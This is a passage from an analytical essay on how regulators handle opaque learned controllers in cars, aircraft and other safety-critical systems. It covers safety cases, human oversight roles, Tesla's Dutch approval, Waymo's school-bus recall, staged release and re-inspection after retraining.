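Neither regulation appears to require manufacturers to explain how a learned controller reaches its decisions. According to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the manufacturer has to describe the system and its safety concept, and give users guidance on how the system works and its limits. But a manufacturer could presumably describe an end-to-end model as one network that turns camera images into a path, without knowing what the network encodes.

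The guidance document is unlikely to fill this gap. It is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules without adding obligations, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) lists topics including operating conditions, simulation, safety cases and reporting, but not the inner workings of a network.

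One proposal for the guidance would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision the car has during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's own tests. If the automated system contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show before approval that it has dealt with the problem. The developer of an end-to-end model might be able to report only that it retrained the network on similar scenes and that the crash no longer happens in simulation. It is unclear whether an authority should accept this as a root cause.

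Japan's October 2026 paper on end-to-end driving says that these systems give limited visibility into their decisions, that the decisions are hard to reproduce, and that the causes of an accident are hard to find. It proposes that the working group identify the issues, discuss whether such systems need separate requirements, and then draft amendments. This suggests that the adopted rules have no such requirements. France had already called transparency the basis for trust in AI in 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence*.

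The draft's data recorder shows how easily people writing rules can assume that a system's design is readable. According to The Yomiuri Shimbun, the recorder would store the car's speed, camera images and the distances to nearby people and objects. If an end-to-end model outputs only a path, its manufacturer would need a separate perception system to estimate those distances, and the distances might have had no influence on how the car drove. A useful first requirement for such models would be that manufacturers keep the exact network and its inputs after every crash.

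It is also unsettled when a retrained network needs new approval. In 2024 the same UN forum recommended that AI updates should not significantly change approved functions without renewed certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). A Dutch proposal of October 2026 would instead regulate the manufacturer's procedures for data, training and monitoring, so that regulators would not have to approve each updated model again. That would help companies that update often, but a manufacturer can follow good procedures and still produce a network that has learned a new shortcut.

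### Aviation's proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for more explanation than the UN forum does. In November 2025 it published proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, for comment. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them, so they would not suffice for a network that flies an aircraft by itself. EASA's concept paper of June 2026 extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the system acts with little or no human involvement. Applicants can use the paper to prepare, but it isn't law.

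EASA makes two demands throughout its work on the subject. The first is learning assurance, which replaces the usual practice of tracing each line of code to a requirement. An applicant defines the conditions in which the network must work, shows that the data represent those conditions, keeps the test data separate from the training data, and gives evidence that performance will carry over to new inputs. The applicant then tests whether small disturbances change the output, and repeats the checks on the flight hardware. This process resembles AMLAS, and an applicant can do most of it without knowing what the network has learned.

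EASA also requires explainability for two audiences. Engineers and accident investigators need enough information to analyse the network's behaviour during development and after an incident. Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations they can use at the time, and a pilot may have only a few seconds. With advanced automation, there may be nobody to read an explanation in time, so the information for engineers matters more. EASA's earlier guidance also accepts that it may not be possible to explain the network well enough, and in that case expects other protection, such as a separate system that supervises the network.

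A regulator such as EASA should ask for interventions showing that a network's output depends on whatever its explanation mentions. If the regulator asks only for an explanation, it will probably get one, even if the explanation has little effect on the output, as is true of some driving models' written reasoning and the paths they plan.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, a detailed process for certifying machine learning in aviation. They were still drafting it when EASA published its proposal in November 2025. A developer can use the draft to plan, but following it may not satisfy an authority until the final version is published and the authority has formally accepted it.

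### Opaque models in other sectors

The table compares what authorities accept for a network that nobody fully understands.

| Sector | Main documents | Legal force | In place of full understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, UN | Regulation No. 185 (June 2026) | Binding where countries apply it, probably from early 2027 | Audited management, safety case, credible tests, reporting |
| Road, EU | Regulation 2022/1426 (August 2022) | Binding | Safety management, tests and simulation, reporting |
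| Road, US | NHTSA guidance (update begun July 2026) | Voluntary, alongside binding vehicle standards | The manufacturer's own certification, then recalls if there is a defect |
| Aviation, EU | NPA 2025-07 (November 2025), concept paper (June 2026) | Proposal and guidance | Learning assurance, explainability, separate safeguards |
| Medical devices, US | Guidance on planned changes (December 2024), draft on AI devices (January 2025) | Guidance, though most higher-risk devices need clearance or approval by law | Clinical or test performance, data for different patient groups, a plan for updates |
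| Nuclear, UK, US and Canada | Joint paper on AI (September 2024) | Guidance, alongside binding licences | Evidence in proportion to the consequences of failure, and backup systems |
| Industrial control | IEC 61508 (2010), ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), EU Machinery Regulation (2023) | The first two are voluntary, and the regulation applies from January 2027 | Conventional safety functions around the network, and outside assessment for some learned safety parts |

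The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already binds manufacturers of fully automated vehicles. In the United States, NHTSA's guidance is voluntary. The agency is updating it, possibly with a chapter on the safety case, and is taking comments until July 2027. China has drafted national rules that are based on the UN text but are more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

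American medical regulators have the most practical way to handle retraining. The maker of an insulin pump with a learned controller could submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and how the changes might affect patients. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. Any other change needs a new review. A similar plan for cars could be a compromise between approving every update and trusting the company's procedures, provided the agreed tests include a new search for shortcuts in each version.

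Nuclear regulators are the most conservative in practice, because reactors already have simple shutdown systems, and a learned controller can operate inside the limits those systems enforce. Industrial plants often use the same arrangement. IEC 61508, the main standard for electronic safety systems, recommends against using AI to correct faults at every safety level except the lowest. The EU Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is unclear whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving, so a manufacturer would be wise to ask.

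No sector in the table requires anyone to know everything a network represents. Aviation comes closest, but it has the fewest learned controllers in service, so its requirements have had little testing in practice.

### Arguments built to persuade

HORIBA MIRA favoured safety cases for automated vehicles because developers could use new methods of assurance while regulators could still examine the whole argument. This is the main advantage of safety cases for novel systems. A safety case can include results from a probe or a planted-defect trial, which a fixed test written in 2018 would not cover.

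Other industries adopted the method after disasters. An explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the public inquiry recommended that every British offshore installation have a safety case. No accident on that scale has happened on a British platform since, although other reforms came in at the same time. The FDA recommended safety cases for infusion pumps after receiving about 56,000 reports of adverse events from 2005 to 2009. In both cases, experienced regulators decided that compliance with detailed rules was not enough, though neither case is a controlled comparison.

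Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, criticized safety cases in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead.

The crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 is the best evidence for her view. A fire after air-to-air refuelling destroyed the aircraft and killed all 14 people on board, even though it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They left about 40% of the hazards open and did not make this clear to the customer. He concluded that a competent safety case would have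 revealed the danger that caused the fire.

Developers of learned controllers also have a legal reason to leave out doubts. The Alliance fears that a manufacturer's internal safety analyses could be used against the manufacturer in American courts, and wants protection from this. The Alliance has an obvious interest in saying so, but the problem is real. If an engineer writes "we do not know whether the car recognizes people lying down", a lawyer for someone the car later hits could quote that sentence against the company. Legal protection for doubts that a company fully discloses to the regulator would encourage candour, though it would also make it harder for injured people to prove negligence.

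Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". The Alliance wants to allow reviewers from inside the company if they are separate enough from the developers. It also claims that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisages. If that is true, it is a reason to build the capacity before approving many cars. But having an outside reviewer isn't enough. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project's independent adviser had approved the work without properly checking it.

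Reviewers therefore need the raw results, enough time, and a reason to look for faults. A regulator can also measure how well they find faults, much as developers can measure inspectors. It could take an old safety case, insert 20 errors, such as a test set that overlaps with the training data or a monitor that shares a camera with the controller, and count how many the reviewers find. If they find only six, the regulator should give little weight to their approval of the next robotaxi.

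## Setting human oversight and releasing control in stages

Even when careful reviewers accept a safety case, some doubts remain, such as whether the simulator omits a condition in which the car would fail to detect a pedestrian. Whoever approves the controller has to decide how much it may do alone despite those doubts, and who will be able to correct it.

### What each kind of overseer can catch

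A person can supervise a learned controller continuously, take over when it asks, answer its questions from a distance, or review its recordings afterwards.

| Role | What she must notice | Time available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervisor | That the car is about to make a mistake, usually without an alarm | Often one or two seconds | Her attention fades when nothing goes wrong |
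| Driver who takes over on request | The alarm, then whatever caused it | About ten seconds | The car has to detect its own trouble |
| Remote assistant | The right answer to the car's question, from its cameras | As long as the car can safely wait | The car asks only when it is unsure, and she may be wrong |
| Reviewer | A pattern across many recordings | Days or weeks | The harm has already happened |

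Continuous supervision is hard because it consists mostly of waiting. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. If a car needs its driver to intervene once in 1,000 hours, an owner who drives for an hour a day will wait nearly three years for the first intervention, and by then she will probably have stopped expecting one. In WardsAuto's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving approved for public roads in The Netherlands*, an engineer at the British vehicle assessor Thatcham Research warns that drivers find it hard to take over again after a long period of low engagement.

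A better network can therefore make a supervised car more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network makes a dangerous error every 100 hours and an alert supervisor catches 99% of these errors. An update reduces the errors to one every 1,000 hours, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 80%. Uncaught errors then double, from one every 10,000 hours to one every 5,000.

before: 1/100 × 0.01 = 1 accident in 10,000 hours

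after: 1/1,000 × 0.20 = 1 accident in 5,000 hours

With takeover on request, the driver does not have to wait for something to go wrong, because the car alerts her when she needs to take over. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, normally gives her at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. Most people need less, but in a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. At 130 km/h a car covers 360 metres in ten seconds, so it has to detect a problem that far ahead or handle it without her until she takes over. It may not detect the problem in time. Uber's car in Tempe determined that Elaine Herzberg was in its path too late for a request for help to be of any use.

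A remote assistant depends on the car in the same way and can also give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to preliminary federal findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car asked an assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without crashing. One person's answer shouldn't be enough to let the car go, because a wrong answer could have killed a child and waiting would have taken only a minute or so.

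Remote staff seem more useful once a car has stopped. When another Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica that month, it braked and stayed in its lane while an assistant called the emergency services. The assistant directed it to the kerb only later. The child reported minor injuries. The Cruise car in San Francisco, by contrast, had moved off by itself within a twentieth of a second.

A reviewer has plenty of time but can examine only recorded events. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo's violations. A company that reviews only the moments its software flagged as difficult would miss any violation that occurred when the software's confidence was high.

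### Supervising a network nobody can predict

Someone supervising a learned controller can't predict its mistakes the way a driving instructor predicts a student's, and her expectations may be wrong. After her car has stopped for 500 people at crosswalks, she will expect it to stop for someone crossing elsewhere, but the network may have learned only to stop at crosswalks.

A person supervising a self-driving car can see a pedestrian ahead, but she can't see whether the network has encoded the pedestrian. Her first sign of trouble is that the car fails to slow down. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and normally brakes gently for people, at 3 m/s².

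normal braking starts at 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 m

If the car is still at full speed at that point, it travels 22.5 metres in the roughly 1.5 seconds she needs to react. She then brakes hard, at 6 m/s², over the last 15 metres.

impact speed = √(15² − 2 × 6 × 15) ≈ 6.7 m/s

So with an attentive supervisor, the car still hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. If she takes 2.5 seconds to react, the car hits the pedestrian before she brakes. If she had known that the car fails to detect people away from crosswalks, she could have reacted as soon as she saw the pedestrian, perhaps 60 metres away, and stopped gently.

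Inspecting the network can help supervisors as well as engineers. If a feature search and closed-loop tests show that a car recognizes red lights partly by whether the car ahead has stopped, its maker can tell drivers to be ready to brake at traffic lights when no car is ahead. The warning could also do some harm, because drivers may relax everywhere else, and the maker is bound to have missed other weaknesses.

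### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators had misleading instruments. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so.

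The Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had disabled or delayed the car's automatic braking and relied on a single bored person to intervene.

A company that relies on a person as a safeguard should measure what share of failures ordinary people catch in that role, for example by planting failures in a simulator after weeks of uneventful use. The decision rule should use that share as c. If it is low, the company should redesign the job rather than write a stricter user agreement, because making people legally responsible doesn't make them react faster.

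### The dispute over Tesla in Europe

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla has since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The car steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself, in towns and on motorways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and remain legally responsible. The system conflicts with existing rules for driver assistance, so Tesla needed an exemption, which EU law allows if the applicant shows at least equivalent safety.

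Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's published evidence for the exemption, argues that a network trained to imitate good drivers cannot fit rules written for deterministic software. It describes collision avoidance and obedience to traffic rules as "natural emergent properties" of this training that demonstrate good understanding. This claim is weak because a network can behave well on familiar roads by using shortcuts. Tesla's stronger argument is that regulators should judge the whole arrangement, including the cabin camera that checks whether the driver is watching.

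The evidence about drivers is mixed. In North America, Tesla's system made 513 million lane changes, and the driver had received an attention warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of them, though that is still about 13 million. Tesla also asked for permission to start manoeuvres whatever the monitoring had detected about the driver. In Europe, over 90% of drivers made at least one safety check before the car crossed a lane line, but they were driving Tesla's engineering vehicles and may have been more careful than customers. Tesla also reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It concedes that it could not adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, so the difference may arise because drivers switch the system on when driving is easy.

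In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own, over 3,000 hours, and an independent review of Tesla's statistics. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. Even if there were no collisions over that distance, the data could only show a rate below one per 600,000 km, while manually driven Teslas in the Netherlands have about one per 2.2 million km. The case for equivalent safety must therefore rest largely on other evidence. RDW's stated reason is "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver". In April RDW claimed that this monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but by June it claimed only that the system was at least as safe.

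The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, doubts that monitoring is enough. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), its letter to the European Commission, cites research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents more crashes than the emergency braking and lane-departure prevention already required in new cars. The letter also cites the NTSB's March 2026 conclusion that overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's American software ignores red lights and fails to warn drivers when glare degrades its cameras. ETSC asked RDW for figures on how hands-off driving affects reaction times and on how the monitoring treats a driver who is holding a phone. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) adds that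 Europe has no independent body to investigate if something goes wrong.

RDW replies that the American and European versions are not comparable. That is a fair answer to the American investigations, but it also weakens Tesla's evidence, since the largest studies in its submission come from North America. For the same reason, the 43 Tesla drivers filmed asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*) don't show that the European version fails, but they are a reason to ask for European data on monitoring.

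The first Dutch results are encouraging but thin. Tesla North (2026) gives the company's figures for 10 April to 5 June.

| Road | Collisions with the system on | Collisions in manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0 in 16.6 million km | 33 in 158.7 million km |
| Other roads | 3 in 7.0 million km | 109 in 152.9 million km |

Tesla claimed that its system had 3.5 times fewer collisions per kilometre than manual driving. But customers used the system mostly on highways, where collisions are rarer. On the same mix of roads, manual driving would have produced about 8.4 collisions, 2.8 times as many as the system. On other roads, the 95% upper limit for the system is about 1.25 collisions per million km, against 0.71 for manual driving, so the system could still be more dangerous there. The figures also leave out collisions that drivers prevented by taking over. RDW described much the same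 period as free of "any relevant incidents", without explaining which incidents count as relevant.

RDW has since tightened the conditions. Drivers could originally let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, but the authority approved a cap of 10% in November, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). A later update warns inattentive drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. By late November, Antena 3's *Sistemul Tesla care permite mașinilor să vireze, să frâneze și să accelereze* counted 12 countries that had approved the system. EU-wide approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that Germany supports the system and that France won't authorize it in its current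 form. As of early December, a committee of member states was due to meet on the 15th and might vote, but the Commission wanted further safety changes first, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026).

ETSC has the better argument about what should be public. RDW may be right that its monitoring works, but outsiders can't check this. A cabin camera can detect where a driver is looking but not whether she is thinking about the road. RDW already requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. It could use these reports to publish how often drivers get attention warnings and how quickly they take over, grouped by how many months they have used the system. If drivers take over more slowly as the months pass, overreliance is growing.

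### Releasing control in stages

Starting in one country with monthly reports is a form of staged release, but nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had the system within about two months. A more cautious release would also limit how many people a new controller can put at risk before anyone knows how well it performs.

The first stage is usually shadow operation. A person drives while the network uses the car's sensor data to plan a path that the car does not follow. Engineers look for moments when the plan would have been dangerous. This puts nobody at risk from the network, but like any open-loop test, it can't show how the network's mistakes would build on one another. The table continues the example of the robotaxi on dry city streets, with invented thresholds.

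| Stage | Enter when | Stop when | Exposure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | The network passes closed-loop simulation | Its plans would have hit someone and engineers can't explain why | None needed |
| Supervised, dry streets, up to 15 m/s | No dangerous plans in 3,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians | The safety driver has to brake for a pedestrian the car missed | 100 cars, 30,000 hours |
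| Driverless, same streets | No misses in 3,000 supervised encounters | The car fails to yield, or its monitor brakes twice as often as before | 20 cars, 10,000 hours |
| Night, rain or a new district, one at a time | The car has passed the earlier stages in that condition | As above, counted separately for each condition | 20 cars, 10,000 hours for each |

The people in charge should write down the stop triggers before the stage begins, since a company with paying passengers will find reasons to call the first failure a fluke. The exposure limit follows from the harm they are willing to risk. If the evidence so far supports at most one failure to yield per 100,000 hours, and they accept an expected 0.1 failures during the stage, then

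hours allowed = 0.1 / (1/100,000) = 10,000

Twenty cars working ten hours a day would reach this limit in 50 days.

Proving the claim would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, far more than those 10,000. Whatever the target rate, a fleet that fails slightly more often than the target would cause about three failures during the hours required. Early stages therefore have to rely on failures that a safety driver catches and on milder warning signs that occur more often, such as braking by the monitor.

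The United States is trying a version of this with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. In July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox the first exemption for commercial robotaxis. The exemption covers parts of eight safety standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). These standards mostly concern the vehicle's equipment, not how well its software drives. But a condition of the exemption lets NHTSA issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as the technology matures. Zoox also needs permission from each state.

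This arrangement suits a learned controller better than a single permanent approval because the regulator can adjust what it authorizes as new evidence arrives. But if NHTSA expands authorizations on request and never narrows them after bad results, the stages will do little for safety. The agency should publish what Zoox must show before each expansion and what would reverse one.

Companies can stage updates in the same way. If a company with a fleet of 1,000 cars tries a new version on 50 of them for a few weeks, any faults it introduces are confined to those 50 cars, but evidence about the new version accumulates 20 times more slowly than if the whole fleet ran it.

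### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were passing such buses in Austin and Atlanta, sometimes after stopping. An Austin school official told School Transportation News that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign, stopping briefly and then going (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

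Waymo told the school district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but the district counted five more violations by 20 November. In early December Waymo spent four hours testing two cars with seven buses in a district car park. Two or three more violations followed. Waymo also recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that month, although it had finished installing the fix on 17 November. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes another violation on 19 December. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

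In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Human drivers in Austin illegally pass the district's buses more than 7,000 times a year, so Waymo's share is tiny, but a fair comparison would need the number of buses each group met.

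Four hours in a car park could not have shown that the problem was solved. Even if each car had met a bus every minute, there would have been only 480 encounters, and handling all of them correctly would show only that the failure rate was probably below about one in 160. The encounters would also have been too alike, with no turning traffic, no children and no hedge hiding a stop arm. Waymo described its work with the district as collecting data on light patterns and conditions, which is a more realistic aim for an afternoon.

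A better retest would vary these details over thousands of simulated encounters, check a sample of them with real buses, and then let a few cars drive near schools before the rest. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-run hours until the fix worked, and Waymo refused. That restriction would have been a small burden compared with the harm it might have prevented.

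The violation on 12 January happened after a remote assistant's mistake, so testing the driving software alone would not have caught it. The retest has to include every person and system that can allow the car to proceed. Waymo's crash record didn't reveal the problem either, because the company's recall filing reported no collisions, as The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) notes. A fleet can have far fewer injuries than human drivers and still repeat one dangerous mistake for months.

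### What to inspect again after retraining

When a developer fixes a fault by retraining, old inspection results may no longer apply, even if the network behaves as before. Suppose one layer's activity is z, and the next step computes the weighted sum u·z. Retraining might apply the same rotation R to both the activity and the weights, giving Rz and Ru, which leaves the sum unchanged.

(Ru)·(Rz) = u·z

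The output stays the same, so no road test would detect the change. But an engineer's old probe, with weights w, now computes w·Rz instead of w·z, and its answers may be meaningless. Real retraining changes more than this, and may also remove the fact or stop the network from using it.

The engineer should run her old probes on the new network without refitting them. If a probe's score falls, she should refit it on new recordings. If the score then recovers, the network probably now represents the fact along a different direction. If it doesn't, she should try other layers before concluding that the network no longer represents the fact. She must also repeat the interventions for every critical fact, including those whose probes still work, because the new plan may depend on something else.

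Feature searches need repeating too. A new sparse autoencoder numbers its features differently, so "feature 58" may now stand for something unrelated. An engineer who removed a shortcut by subtracting its old direction could now be removing something useful. A monitor that reads the network's activity needs new thresholds. Proofs about a network hold only for its exact weights, so they no longer apply after any retraining.

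The developer should also run the full set of closed-loop tests, not just the scenes that prompted the repair, along with new scenes that no engineer used for tuning. The developer can keep the existing hazard list unless the operational design domain has changed, and can keep the verification of a separate fallback if the fallback's code, inputs and underlying assumptions have not changed.

Repeating all these checks for weekly updates would be expensive. Probes and simulations can run automatically on every version, while skilled inspectors do a full feature search only on versions that will go to the whole fleet. If the developer can't afford even that, it should update less often.

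### How much authority to grant

The controller's maximum authority depends on whether there is a safe fallback, whether the network encodes the critical facts in time, and whether failures are reversible. A fallback counts as safe only if it works in the situations where the controller fails. The critical facts count as encoded in time if probes find them before the deadline and interventions show that the controller uses them, or if the controller has a long track record in the same conditions. A failure is reversible if people can undo the harm.

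| Safe fallback? | Critical facts encoded in time? | Failure reversible? | Most authority to grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Acts alone, and people review the recordings |
| Yes | Yes | No | Acts alone in a narrow domain, which widens in stages |
| Yes | No | Yes | Acts alone inside enforced limits, with an exposure limit |
| Yes | No | No | Acts under a supervisor who has time to intervene |
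| No | Yes | Yes | Acts alone in small trials |
| No | Yes | No | Proposes actions, which a person checks and carries out |
| No | No | Yes | Acts in small trials with a person present |
| No | No | No | Shadow operation only |

The limit on expected harm still applies in every row, so a controller may deserve less authority than the table allows.

Suppose the robotaxi can safely stop as a fallback on dry city streets, and inspection and testing show that it encodes a crossing pedestrian in time. The car may then drive alone on those streets, expanding in stages because hitting someone is irreversible. In the earlier rain example, it recognizes pedestrians too late to stop from 15 m/s, so the second answer becomes no and the car needs a supervisor. If it slows to 12.5 m/s, the answer is yes again. On a motorway, stopping in a live lane may not be safe, so the first answer changes too.

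An aircraft function can move between rows within seconds. Suppose a network guides an aircraft down to a runway and checks that the runway is clear. Inspectors have shown that it encodes other aircraft and vehicles in time, but not people. At least 60 metres above the ground, the pilots can still climb away, so the network may fly the approach while they supervise. Below that height, it may be too late to climb away, so all three answers become no. The pilots should then land the aircraft themselves while the network runs in shadow.

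Suppose a network adjusts the temperature of a chemical reactor to save energy, and nobody has shown that it encodes the early signs of a runaway reaction. A separate shutdown system, with its own sensors, cuts the heating and starts emergency cooling at a fixed temperature. If engineers have shown that this system prevents an explosion whatever the network does, the worst the network can do is spoil a batch, which the plant can throw away. The network may then act alone between fixed temperature limits, and staff can review its decisions the next day. If the reaction can run away faster than the emergency cooling works, the network should only run in shadow mode, where its outputs are recorded but don't control the reactor, until the plant has a faster shutdown system.
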